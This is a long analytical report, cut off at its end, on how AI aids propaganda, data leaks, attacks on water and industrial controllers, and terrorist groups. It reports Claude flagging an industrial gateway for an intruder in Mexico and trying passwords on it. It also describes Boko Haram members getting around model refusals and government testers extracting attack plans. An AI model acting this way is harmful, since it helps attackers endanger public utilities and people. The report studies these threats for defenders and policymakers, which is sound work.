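AI-written propaganda can persuade people who read it. In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues published an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans that compared articles from real covert campaigns with imitations written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read an original and 43.5 per cent of those who read an imitation. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on a study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, in which conversations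 with AI models changed political opinions more than a single written message did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but inaccuracy would not deter a propagandist.

Participants in both experiments had agreed to read or talk, whereas a real operation has to get people's attention first. Agreeing with a statement in a survey is also a much smaller step than joining an armed group. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

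CSIS makes a similar point about terrorists: "Most propaganda fails". Many people who see extremist material reject it, and groups often discredit themselves through brutality or infighting. But a terrorist group does not need to persuade many people, and a campaign that fails with 99,999 out of 100,000 readers may still produce one attacker. Average effects on opinion are therefore a better guide to political campaigns than to terrorist recruitment.

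Chatbots may let influence campaigns reach people without having followers. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states. Researchers think its unknown owners wrote for the programs that collect text for chatbots, hoping the chatbots would repeat it to voters. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that chatbots occasionally link to material from foreign influence operations. If this tactic worked reliably, the amount of content would matter more than on social media, since a few dozen articles might make up most of what a chatbot can find about an obscure local race.

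### Stolen and invented leaks

Hackers can supply material for an influence operation by stealing private documents and publishing them, a tactic known as hack-and-leak. Russia's GRU did this with Democratic Party emails in 2016. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report came close to it with far fewer resources, using stolen API keys. The attacker, a French speaker, targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. AI agents copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The attacker also built a search engine for doxxing, or exposing people's private information to harass or frighten them.

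Most of a hacktivist's supporters can do little with a raw database, but with a search engine they can look up a neighbour or a local candidate. AI can also find the most embarrassing message in a large archive, much as Smeets feared extortionists would use it to find the most damaging file. A group with a political aim may prefer a message that is embarrassing out of context, so it has less need for an expert who understands the whole archive.

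Some groups exaggerate what they have stolen or what they can do with it. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the electric current of car chargers in customers' homes. Such a claim can frighten people even if it is false, and the company may need days to check it. CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* cites a Microsoft report on how Iran combined cyber operations, false personas and manipulated content during the Israel-Hamas war.

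A group can fake a leak by forging documents, without breaking into a network. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk. In the Central African Republic, the operative who supplied the radio station also forged letters from the defence ministry, using the ministry's original design files. Forgery removes nearly every technical barrier for a group with no hackers, but the group still has to get someone credible to publish the documents. Mixing a few forgeries into a real leak makes that easier, because journalists who verify the first documents they check may trust the rest.

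## Attacks on water, power and other industrial systems

An attack on an industrial control system can disrupt pumps, valves and motors and leave a town without water. To do this deliberately, a group needs people who can program unfamiliar equipment and people who understand the process the equipment controls. AI now does much of the programming, but it has helped less with the engineering.

### How a controller runs a pump

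Suppose a small town gets its water from a well. A pump lifts the water into a tank on a hill, and gravity supplies the pressure in the pipes. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and reports it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that controls pumps and valves (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). The controller starts the pump when the tank is 60 per cent full and stops it at 90 per cent. Engineers call these values setpoints. An operator watches the process on a screen, the human-machine interface, which displays alarms and lets the operator change the setpoints.

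Some of the town's protections do not depend on the controller. An overflow pipe carries away excess water, a switch cuts the power if the motor overheats, and a worker can run the pump by hand. More dangerous plants also have separate safety controllers that shut down a process when it leaves its safe range.

Suppose a town pumps water from a well into a tank that holds 600,000 litres, and uses 40,000 litres an hour. If an intruder stops the pump when the tank is two-thirds full, the remaining 400,000 litres will last ten hours. An operator who sees the alarm has time to drive to the well and start the pump by hand. If the intruder has also frozen the operator's display, the operator may not find out until residents complain about low pressure.

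### Reaching a controller and causing a chosen effect

Many utilities connect controllers at remote sites to the internet so that staff and contractors can check them without travelling. Some have no firewall and either a weak password or no password. An attacker who finds one of these controllers can often change its settings without exploiting a software flaw, but still has to know which change will cause the intended damage.

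| Attacker's aim | What the attacker needs | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a controller | An exposed device, and often a weak password | Taking the device off the internet |
| Stop operators from seeing or controlling the process | The ability to change a password or setting | Backup access; manual operation limits the harm |
| Cause a chosen physical effect | Knowledge of that plant's process, equipment and protections | Safety equipment and alert operators |

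Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) contrasts two attacks on Israeli targets. In one, an intruder changed valve settings at a food producer so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the refrigeration compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The incident response company blamed Cyber Isnaad Front, which it considers a false identity directed by the Iranian state. The other attack used ZionSiphon, malware meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at treatment and desalination plants. The malware deleted itself because of a coding mistake, and its developers had not finished the part that would have changed the industrial process.

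Help Net Security attributes the difference to knowledge of the machinery. That explains the ruined compressors well, but ZionSiphon failed first because of a programming mistake, which an AI coding assistant might have caught. Even with that mistake fixed, somebody would have had to write the unfinished part of the malware, which requires knowledge of how a water plant works.

### Hacktivists and exposed controls

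In December 2025, the FBI and partner agencies in several countries described attacks on industrial systems by four pro-Russian groups: CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, NoName057(16), Z-Pentest and Sector16. The groups look for operators' screens exposed to the internet, guess the password if there is one, and change whatever the screen lets them change. They then publish videos of what they did. These methods are cheap, easy to copy and don't require AI.

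The agencies found that the groups often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt. They intend to cause physical damage but cannot predict what their changes will do. They choose victims mainly because the systems are within reach, research the company only after breaking in, and often name the wrong one. The most common effect is that the victim's operators temporarily cannot monitor the process and have to manage it by hand. Some attacks had caused physical damage, but none had injured anyone by that date.

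The groups also exaggerate their successes, so evidence from other sources is useful. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (October 2025) states that the centre and the Canadian police had received several reports of such incidents, including one at a water facility.

Groups learned these methods from one another. CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn started with DDoS attacks and turned to industrial controls in late 2023, when it claimed intrusions at a European wastewater plant and two American dairy farms. By September 2024 its administrators were dissatisfied with the GRU's support, and they founded Z-Pentest with an administrator of NoName057(16). The new group mostly avoided DDoS attacks because industrial intrusions attract more media attention. Z-Pentest then worked with Sector16, a group of novices formed in January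 2025, which later claimed intrusions of its own.

The agencies believe that Z-Pentest operates separately from the GRU. If so, it is better evidence than its predecessor of what hacktivists can do without a sponsor, although its founders gained their experience in groups that the Russian state supported.

### The decoy water plant

In September 2025 the pro-Russian hacktivist group TwoNet attacked a decoy that the security company Forescout had put online to look like a water treatment plant's control system. TwoNet had appeared in January and begun with DDoS attacks. In the 27 hours after logging in, it defaced the login page, disconnected the controllers from the display, changed setpoints and switched off logs and alarms. The group then claimed to have disrupted a Dutch water facility, according to The Record's *Pro-Russian hackers caught bragging about attack on fake water utility*.

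TwoNet worked only through the operator's screen, where a changed number looks the same whether or not any water moves. ARTEX's agents made a similar mistake when they took a server's reply as proof that they had stolen money. An attacker who can see only the controls needs another way to check the physical result, such as a person near the plant or local news reports.

Peterson (2025), an industrial security consultant, took the boast as evidence that the attackers believed the plant was real. He could not tell whether people with more industrial experience should have recognised the decoy, because he did not know how realistic it was. He also considered it a very easy target, so the group's success in breaking in is weak evidence of skill. Its false claim suggests fairly strongly that it did not understand what it had reached.

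Groups that boast about their attacks may be less skilled than attackers who keep quiet. Earlier in the year, Forescout's decoys had recorded tampering from four internet addresses in Iran. The attackers appeared to be working by hand and were familiar with several industrial communication protocols. Forescout notes that such attackers rarely announce their attacks.

### An AI-assisted attempt in Mexico

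In January 2026, an attacker who had broken into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was looking for data to steal when the AI model Claude found a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment and rated it a valuable target. Claude had also written the attacker's 17,000-line program for working inside the network. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes the intrusion as part of a campaign against several Mexican government bodies by someone investigators have not identified.

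When the attacker told Claude to attack the gateway, Claude tried likely passwords, but none worked. According to Help Net Security, the industrial security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

Help Net Security concludes that AI is beginning to supply the engineering knowledge whose scarcity has kept attacks on industrial systems rare. The case supports a weaker conclusion, because recognising a gateway on a network is far easier than knowing which valve setting will destroy a compressor. But the attacker might never have noticed the gateway without Claude. AI can therefore increase the number of attackers who try to reach industrial systems, including some who broke in for another reason.

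### The summer 2026 campaign against American water systems

On 7 April 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency and three other agencies reported that hackers affiliated with Iran had broken into industrial controllers at American water plants and disrupted some of them (EPA, 2026). On 22 July the FBI and CISA added that Iranian hackers had altered controllers' programs in ways that could let a system become unsafe without alerting its operators (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

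A larger wave of attacks began within days. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that several towns in Minnesota disclosed problems at their water plants between 26 and 28 July, and that Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. By 30 July, when the FBI published *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The attackers had changed passwords and network addresses on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment connected to them. At least one organisation also found altered controller programs at several sites.

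Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so some towns told residents to boil their water. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators briefly suspended water service in some places and dealt with sewage floods in others. Utilities isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

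The FBI found that the harm depended on what each controller did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. Losing a controller that only reported the level in a tank left the operators without a reading, while losing one that ran a pump could stop the water. The attackers may not have known which kind they had reached, and they would not need to know just to lock out the operators.

Estimates of the number of victims grew through August. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* relied on unnamed sources for its count. Late in the month, SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported the first official national figure. CISA had counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted in July, which does not mean that 100 utilities were disrupted. NPR puts the number of American water and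 wastewater systems at more than 150,000, so CISA's figure is about one in 1,500.

The FBI noted that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attack that worked on one customer might work on others. CISA added that utilities of all sizes were targets, and that even a well-run utility could have a connection installed by a supplier.

The evidence that Iran was responsible for the July wave is circumstantial. The FBI named nobody in its 30 July announcement, and in early September Cybersecurity Dive was still calling the attackers "suspected Iran-linked". Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS that she would be shocked if Iran were not behind the attacks. She pointed to Iran's recent attacks on the same kind of equipment and asked whether it had a motive. The war with the United States plainly gave it one, but a hacktivist group that supported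 Iran would have the same motive and could have copied the method. Iran is still the most likely suspect in July, because officials attributed the spring attacks to it.

A British case is even less certain. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) repeats a report by The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a power plant at around the same time. The shutdown did not affect the wider electricity supply. The public does not know the type of plant or which devices the hackers reached, and so cannot tell whether the hackers intended the shutdown or the operators shut the plant down as a precaution.

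The FBI did not mention AI in its account of the July attacks, and attackers do not need AI to change a password. AI might have helped them find exposed controllers or move from one to the next faster, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

The first official American warning about AI-assisted attacks on these controllers came on 19 August. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued jointly with CISA, the FBI and two other agencies, describes unidentified attackers who were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers. They disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and used them to read and change data on the devices. The controllers most at risk were open to the internet and had outdated software or poor protection. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy,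 water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

The agencies judged that the attackers were probably refining their tools, studying particular facilities and preparing to disrupt them later. They reported no physical damage. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools, but gave no figure for the reduction and did not explain how they identified AI's role in the scripts.

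News coverage often treated the activity described in the August warning and the July attacks as one campaign. They may be connected, because *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) notes that Iranian-affiliated hackers had targeted Siemens controllers along with other makes. But the FBI had observed the July attacks only on Rockwell controllers, and the August warning named no country or group. The warning therefore doesn't show that AI caused July's floods, so the July attacks are not evidence of what AI-written scripts can do to a water plant.

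Experts Sabin interviewed thought AI had changed how attackers prepare for such attacks more than how they gain access. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it. A model trained on public manuals can now write a first draft of a script in minutes. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig that time had replaced expertise as the barrier.

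Proctor also said the disruption would require few resources once the attackers had finished their reconnaissance. That is true if they only want to stop the controllers, as the July attackers did. An attacker who wants a particular physical result still has to find out what each controller does and how the plant will respond, and reading a controller's memory provides only some of that information.

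### Tests on industrial devices

Forescout published a more detailed test on 1 September. Its researchers had previously written an exploit that could run their own code on a controller made by WAGO. They tested whether Claude could adapt it to a similar controller, using a copy of that controller's software and a physical device to test on. Forescout reports that Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help.

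The researchers first used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which crashed the controller but failed to run code on it. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the relevant part of the software and corrected it when it followed false leads. The final stage took eight and a half hours of work, spread over several days, and cost $536. Once Claude had solved the main problem, it produced two working versions of the exploit in 12 minutes. Both made the controller send a harmless network message without changing a physical process.

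The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a tool for operating the controller remotely. One of its attempts permanently disabled the controller. An attacker with spare controllers could try again, but one experimenting on a victim's equipment would lose access and probably alert the operators. Disabling the controller might still be enough for an attacker who only wanted to cause damage.

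Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. The test therefore gives no evidence that AI helps experts with this task, and it did not include a novice. Attackers could also do more by the end of 2026 than the test showed, because Opus 4.6 was already well behind the strongest models.

Dragos had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier generation of tools. IIoT World describes how Dragos researcher Jimmy Wylie tried to recreate FrostyGoop, a piece of industrial malware, with AI coding assistants. AI sped up the work but struggled with specialised industrial protocols. To disrupt a physical process, Wylie would still have needed to build a test system, understand the target and design the attack for that particular site. IIoT World concludes that AI does not lower the expertise barrier. The NSA's warning, which seems to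 contradict this, was about scripts that break into well-documented controllers, whereas Dragos was considering malware that has a planned physical effect.

Models have become much better at planning attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 21 October 2026) reports that Frenos tested ten models, and that the tests included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about possible targets, and the model had to put together the steps.

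| Models tested by Frenos | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the United States | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos used a fairly simple framework, and its researchers thought a better one might have improved the results. The models did not carry out the plans, so a 90 per cent success rate does not mean that nine attacks in ten would work. The models also received target information that a real attacker would have to collect. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard for others to check. It also sells security testing to operators of industrial systems.

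The test is still evidence about groups with little industrial experience, because someone with access to one of the three best models would have help devising the steps. Even the best open-weight model failed nearly two-thirds of the time. If open models trail by the usual half a year or so in this kind of planning, they might match those three in spring 2027. A group would then still need a way to tell a good plan from a bad one without trying it on a working plant.

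Some tests go beyond planning, including AISI's simulated attack on industrial controls. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how specialists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, much faster than they could have without it. The specialists were trying to help defenders, and they had a realistic test system, which most hacktivists lack.

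### Which barriers have fallen

AI tools have lowered the barrier to programming for unfamiliar devices more than any other. A group no longer needs a specialist in each manufacturer's equipment to write a basic tool for a well-documented controller. This makes little difference to the simplest attacks, in which hacktivists only have to guess a password and change numbers on a screen. It matters more to a group that wants to attack several makes of controller or build tools that look legitimate. The models Forescout tested still had difficulty adapting a complex exploit to a new device, but newer models have improved fastest at programming.

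AI is lowering the barrier of process knowledge more slowly. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, one security specialist worries that hacktivists could use AI to learn how industrial processes work from public drawings and manuals. Attackers can use a model to learn why liquid damages a compressor or why a pump should not run dry, but a model alone won't give them a particular plant's pump connections or the unrecorded changes its engineers made ten years ago. They can steal some of this information and have a model interpret it, but they first have to get into the right network and stay there.

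Even experienced attackers spend a long time mapping industrial systems. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that a group it calls Kamacite mapped industrial control processes across American infrastructure throughout 2025. An AI agent might shorten this mapping considerably, but attackers would still need to test the attack, because they may get only one try on a real plant.

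Safety equipment is a separate obstacle, since an attacker who controls a pump may not control the switch that protects its motor. Some safety systems are computers, and Forescout's researchers worked out how to override one on a movable bridge, though this took substantial expertise and effort. A mechanical relief valve has no software to attack, so an attacker would have to find an effect that the valve does not prevent.

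Many of the July attacks did less harm because workers could turn pumps on by hand, which AI cannot prevent. But manual operation works only if the utility has enough trained staff who can reach the equipment in time. One worker can look after a single well during an attack but could not run 20 remote pumping stations locked at the same time. AI could weaken this protection by making it easier to attack many controllers together, even if it doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of water treatment.

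These remaining barriers protect mainly against planned damage. A group that doesn't care what breaks can change settings at random, and the pro-Russian hacktivists have caused some damage that way. Suppose one careless intrusion in 200 damages equipment. A group that manages 20 intrusions a year would damage equipment once every ten years on average. If it used AI agents to manage 2,000, it would do so ten times a year, even if it still didn't know how the plants worked.

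## What terrorist and insurgent groups have done, and what still holds them back

Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis have spied on their opponents through phones and servers for years. Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Boko Haram have achieved much less in cyber operations, although Islamic State and al-Qaeda have tried to recruit hackers. The most detailed evidence of a terrorist group organising itself around AI comes from Boko Haram, but its members describe using AI for fighting on the ground.

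### Islamic State

In June 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a student from Kosovo living in Malaysia, broke into an American retailer's server. He searched its customer records for military and government email addresses and sent the details of about 1,300 people to Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined Islamic State in Syria. On 11 August Hussain published the list in the name of the "Islamic State Hacking Division" and boasted that the group had hacked the American military and government.

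An American air strike killed Hussain 13 days later. Malaysian police arrested Ferizi that autumn, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The operation had depended on just one competent hacker and one well-known publicist, and the group could not easily replace either. Ferizi had found the names in a shop's records, so he did not need to hack the American military.

Other supporters kept publishing "kill lists" of people they wanted sympathisers to attack, and had released at least 19 by June 2016. In April 2016, four pro-Islamic State hacking groups merged as the United Cyber Caliphate, which published a list of 8,786 people a year later. Much of the information on such lists was public, out of date or copied from old breaches, and some of the people had no connection with any government. The hackers mostly broke into small, poorly protected websites, including those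 of a solar panel company in the English town of Battle and some 20 Australian businesses. Researchers found no evidence that Islamic State's leaders directed this work. Russia's GRU had used a very similar name when it attacked TV5Monde, so the name alone is poor evidence of who was behind an attack.

Most of Islamic State's online activity after 2014 served recruitment, propaganda and fundraising, according to Sergey Elkind's *ISIS's Current Cyber Ambitions* (2026), published by GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. One of the few early cyberattacks he describes hit Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, a group of citizen journalists who reported on Islamic State's rule in Raqqa, Syria. In November 2014 they said that somebody had attacked them with custom malware. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found circumstantial evidence that pro-Islamic State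 hackers were responsible but could not rule out others.

The malware did little more than report the victim's internet address and some details of the computer. That could still be dangerous in a city where Islamic State could search buildings and arrest people. If the group was responsible, this attack was probably more useful to it than the kill lists, because its forces in the city could act on the information that even a simple tool collected.

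In a report attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), a UN team that monitors sanctions found that both Islamic State and al-Qaeda were appealing to computer experts to join them. These appeals are good evidence of intent but weak evidence of ability, since a group with enough experts would have less reason to advertise for them.

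Islamic State is also poorly placed to organise any experts who do join. The United Nations reported in 2026 that counter-terrorism operations had left the group less able to direct operations centrally. In its next assessment, summarised in Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the UN monitoring team described the group as weakened by the loss of leaders, including its deputy leader in May 2026, but still potent in propaganda.

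### Al-Qaeda and the Cyber Jihad Movement

The Cyber Jihad Movement appeared in June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. It claimed DDoS attacks on the Israeli telecommunications company Bezeq International and, with another group, on The Times of Israel's website. It also announced a campaign against European governments. In August it pledged allegiance to Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader.

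In *Al-Qaeda's Cyber Jihad Movement*, Alexe (2026) calls the group al-Qaeda's primary cyber arm and points out that al-Adel, in his own writings, recommended hacking transport and infrastructure. The UN monitoring team wrote only that the pledge "potentially" increased al-Qaeda's capabilities. A pledge takes little effort from a hacktivist group and brings it publicity. Alexe does not describe al-Qaeda giving the hackers any money, tools or orders. The monitoring team considered al-Qaeda's leadership cohesive but isolated.

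On 4 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the movement announced it was joining "pro-Iranian hacker movements and groups". It also promised help to the Pakistani Taliban and to Afghanistan's Taliban government. Al-Qaeda is Sunni and Iran's government is Shia. Alexe describes the statement as the first open declaration of cooperation between hackers from the two sides.

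The statement did not unite al-Qaeda's sympathisers. GNET found that some celebrated Iranian missile strikes on Israel, while others used the war to call for attacks on Western targets but avoided expressing solidarity with Iran. HSToday's *Cyber Group Loyal to Al-Qaeda Announces ‘Cyber Jihad’ Targeting Governments Worldwide* reports that the statement reached an encrypted platform run by al-Qaeda on 9 March, when one user posted it at another's request. This was a quiet launch for an official cyber arm, though al-Qaeda may have promoted it elsewhere.

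Alexe thinks the alliance could give the movement access to attack scripts and malware. Pro-Iranian groups exchange these through the Electronic Operations Room, which they set up on the first day of the war. How much the movement gained depends on how organised the network was. The security company SecurityScorecard studied 250,000 messages from 178 groups active in the 2025 war. The timing of attacks and the exchange of targets suggested to its researchers that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were coordinating them.

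Graphika's *Everything Everywhere All at Once* instead attributed most of the hacktivist attacks it observed in the same war to independent supporters, including more than 100 groups from the wider pro-Palestinian and pro-Russian movements. Both findings could be correct if a few state-run groups set the direction and many volunteers followed. DomainTools' *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a loose mix of groups that share target lists, rent DDoS services and recycle old breach data. A group that joined such a network would gain few tools it could not have bought itself.

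Cybersecurity News reports that the movement mostly attracts recruits and spreads propaganda, while other groups do more of the disruption. Alexe suggests that language models could help the movement find vulnerable targets and tailor its appeals to different audiences, but gives no example of it using them this way.

She also argues that the movement can hide its attacks among the many that pro-Iranian groups carry out. This would help it avoid arrest and retaliation, but a terrorist group also needs people to know whom to fear, and al-Qaeda would get little credit for attacks that nobody could tell from Iranian ones.

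### Boko Haram's AI units

The name Boko Haram covers two rival factions in north-east Nigeria, one of which belongs to Islamic State. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a report on their use of AI in July 2026 and returned to the subject in December. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), she writes that former members told her they had begun using AI years earlier.

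Her evidence comes from 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. She explained in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the group for almost a decade, and that people talked to her only after she had built trust.

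The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other commercial models before, during and after attacks. They asked the models for help with explosives and used them to identify captured military equipment and review operations that had gone badly. One former fighter recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 men died, and said the group had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

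Both factions set up specialist units to query the models, manage paid accounts and train commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent questions to the unit or a commander, who relayed the answers. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025 and supplied laptops. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session. When a model refused a request, trained users found ways around it, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts.

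Users did not need to type, because some models accept spoken questions. A former member quoted by ADF, a magazine about African security, compared the technology to "a human robot". Speech could make AI useful to fighters who read and write poorly, though they would still need an internet connection and would have to speak a language that the model handles well.

According to HSToday, the factions used AI to fight better, plan better and protect their own security. None of the uses it lists is a cyber operation, so Juelich's findings do not show that Boko Haram can hack anyone. But if the group decided to try, it would already have an AI unit, paid accounts and outside trainers.

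The interviews are better evidence of how the factions organised their use of AI than of how much it helped them. Former members may misremember, exaggerate or credit AI with improvements that came from experience. Juelich did not measure the improvement, and she does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports her view that AI may so far have helped only with planning and troubleshooting. She also finished her interviews before ARTEX appeared, so they cannot show whether the factions have since tried agent frameworks.

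Juelich's December article also cites tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), published on 18 November. GAO investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to obtain what they considered viable plans for several kinds of terrorist attack, including strikes on the electrical grid. The tests show that the models' safeguards can fail, but carrying out an attack is much harder than planning one.

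### The case for gradual change

In the July 2026 CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that terrorists are cautious about new methods because a weapon that fails wastes money and embarrasses the group, and long experiments give intelligence services more chances to discover its members. Guns and several types of bomb, which remain cheap and reliable, accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

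Many groups are also poor, divided into factions and short of scientists and engineers. They usually adopt a technology after companies or governments have proved that it works, as Islamic State did with social media. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They predict that less skilled attackers will become modestly more competent, but that highly sophisticated attacks will not increase dramatically.

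The record of Islamic State and al-Qaeda hackers fits this argument well. Cheap DDoS services and published attack tools have been available for more than a decade, and neither group has done much with them. But the 80 per cent figure reflects choices that groups made when serious hacking required specialists, so it is weaker evidence of what they would choose if hacking became as easy as buying a gun.

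Boko Haram's record supports only part of Byman and Subrahmanian's argument. As they would expect, its factions used commercial products to improve familiar methods. But the two factions, though divided and hunted, also created specialist units, and their foreign training began as early as 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. In his introduction to Juelich's December article, Byman himself described terrorist groups as "eagerly turning" to AI for much more than propaganda.

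In February the UN monitoring team wrote that terrorists had become more proficient with AI, mainly in propaganda, but that this was not a step change in capability. But in June Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI and other new technologies had "supercharged" terrorists' ability to recruit, raise money and plan attacks, according to IANS's *AI, digital platforms super-charging terrorist capabilities* (2026). Neither the team nor Guterres identified a cyberattack that AI had made possible.

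### The case for faster change

Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, accepts that terrorists are rarely the first to adopt a technology but expects AI to matter a great deal once they adopt it. He writes that AI can turn "mediocre engineers into good ones and non-engineers into builders". Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but he thinks they are good enough for groups that do not need precision. He wrote mainly about drones and other autonomous weapons. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

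His argument applies to hacking too, because an attacker who will accept any victim can use a cheap model and move on to another victim when it fails. He recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and that within three years the group was adopting it in earnest. If terrorists took as long to adopt agent frameworks, they would be using them widely by about 2029. We could therefore infer little about the next few years from a lack of known cases in 2026.

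*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI lets terrorists carry out large-scale attacks that were once limited to states, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. AI systems have since broken into simulated company networks by themselves, which makes this more plausible. But agents still struggle with the plant-specific knowledge needed for a planned cyberattack on physical equipment, and there is no public case of a terrorist group carrying one out.

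A movement may also need only a few capable supporters who act alone, such as Ferizi or the French-speaking hacktivist who used AI agents to copy 140,000 records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 people follow a movement online, 1 per cent of them would break the law for it, and one in 200 of those could carry out a serious intrusion. The movement would have one such hacker. If AI agents enabled one in ten of the willing people to do it, the movement would have 20 without persuading anyone new to join.

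These supporters would not need orders, which is an advantage for a group like Islamic State that has lost much of its central control. They would also choose their own targets, probably starting with the easiest. This would likely lead to more data theft and disruption in the movement's name, with little connection to its strategy.

Sara Harmouch, a researcher at George Washington University, argues in Newsweek Japan's *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* ("How are terrorist organisations using AI?") that Islamic State wants AI for immediate use, while al-Qaeda is thinking longer term. If she is right, Islamic State's supporters will probably experiment with hacking agents before al-Qaeda's do.

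### Willingness

A group has to want a cyberattack enough to divert people from other work. Suppose an intrusion attempt takes five people six months and succeeds one time in ten. Each success would then take 300 person-months. If one person with an AI agent could make an attempt in a month, with the same chance of success, each success would take ten person-months. Better agents would therefore make it easier for a group to try hacking without giving up its usual methods.

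A group that wants to kill or terrify people gains little from taking a website offline for an hour, however easy the attack is. An insurgent group may value stolen military plans much more, so easier hacking would probably change its behaviour sooner.

Some groups also have reasons to avoid the most harmful attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that terrorists with close ties to local people risk losing recruits, resources and legitimacy if they kill indiscriminately. The paper is about catastrophic terrorism, but the same reasoning applies to cutting off the water in a region the group wants to govern. It applies much less to a lone supporter abroad. AI agents would not change a group's local ties, but they could give more power to people who have no such ties.

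Religious objections to AI seem to be weakening. Alexe notes that earlier jihadists questioned whether AI contradicted divine guidance, but that Islamic State's Khorasan branch now endorses recruiters' use of it. One former Boko Haram commander told Juelich: "God has helped us, and so will AI."

### Secrecy

AI agents can reduce some of the risks that Byman and Subrahmanian describe. A group can practise on its own computers, without renting a training site or bringing in a teacher, and fewer people need to know about the plan. If the group runs an open-weight model on those computers, it also has no conversations stored with an AI company for the company to read.

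The attack itself is harder to hide because current AI agents produce so much detectable activity. Agents that produced less would lower this barrier, unless defenders' AI became better at finding them.

People also give themselves away in ways that an agent cannot prevent. After the retailer's staff removed his software, Ferizi emailed them to complain and demanded two bitcoins, then worth about $500. Boko Haram's factions reduced such risks by letting only selected people use AI, but a movement that relies on volunteers cannot control what they do. Terrorists attract far more attention from intelligence services than ordinary criminals, so the same mistake is more likely to lead to an arrest or an air strike.

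### Money and computing power

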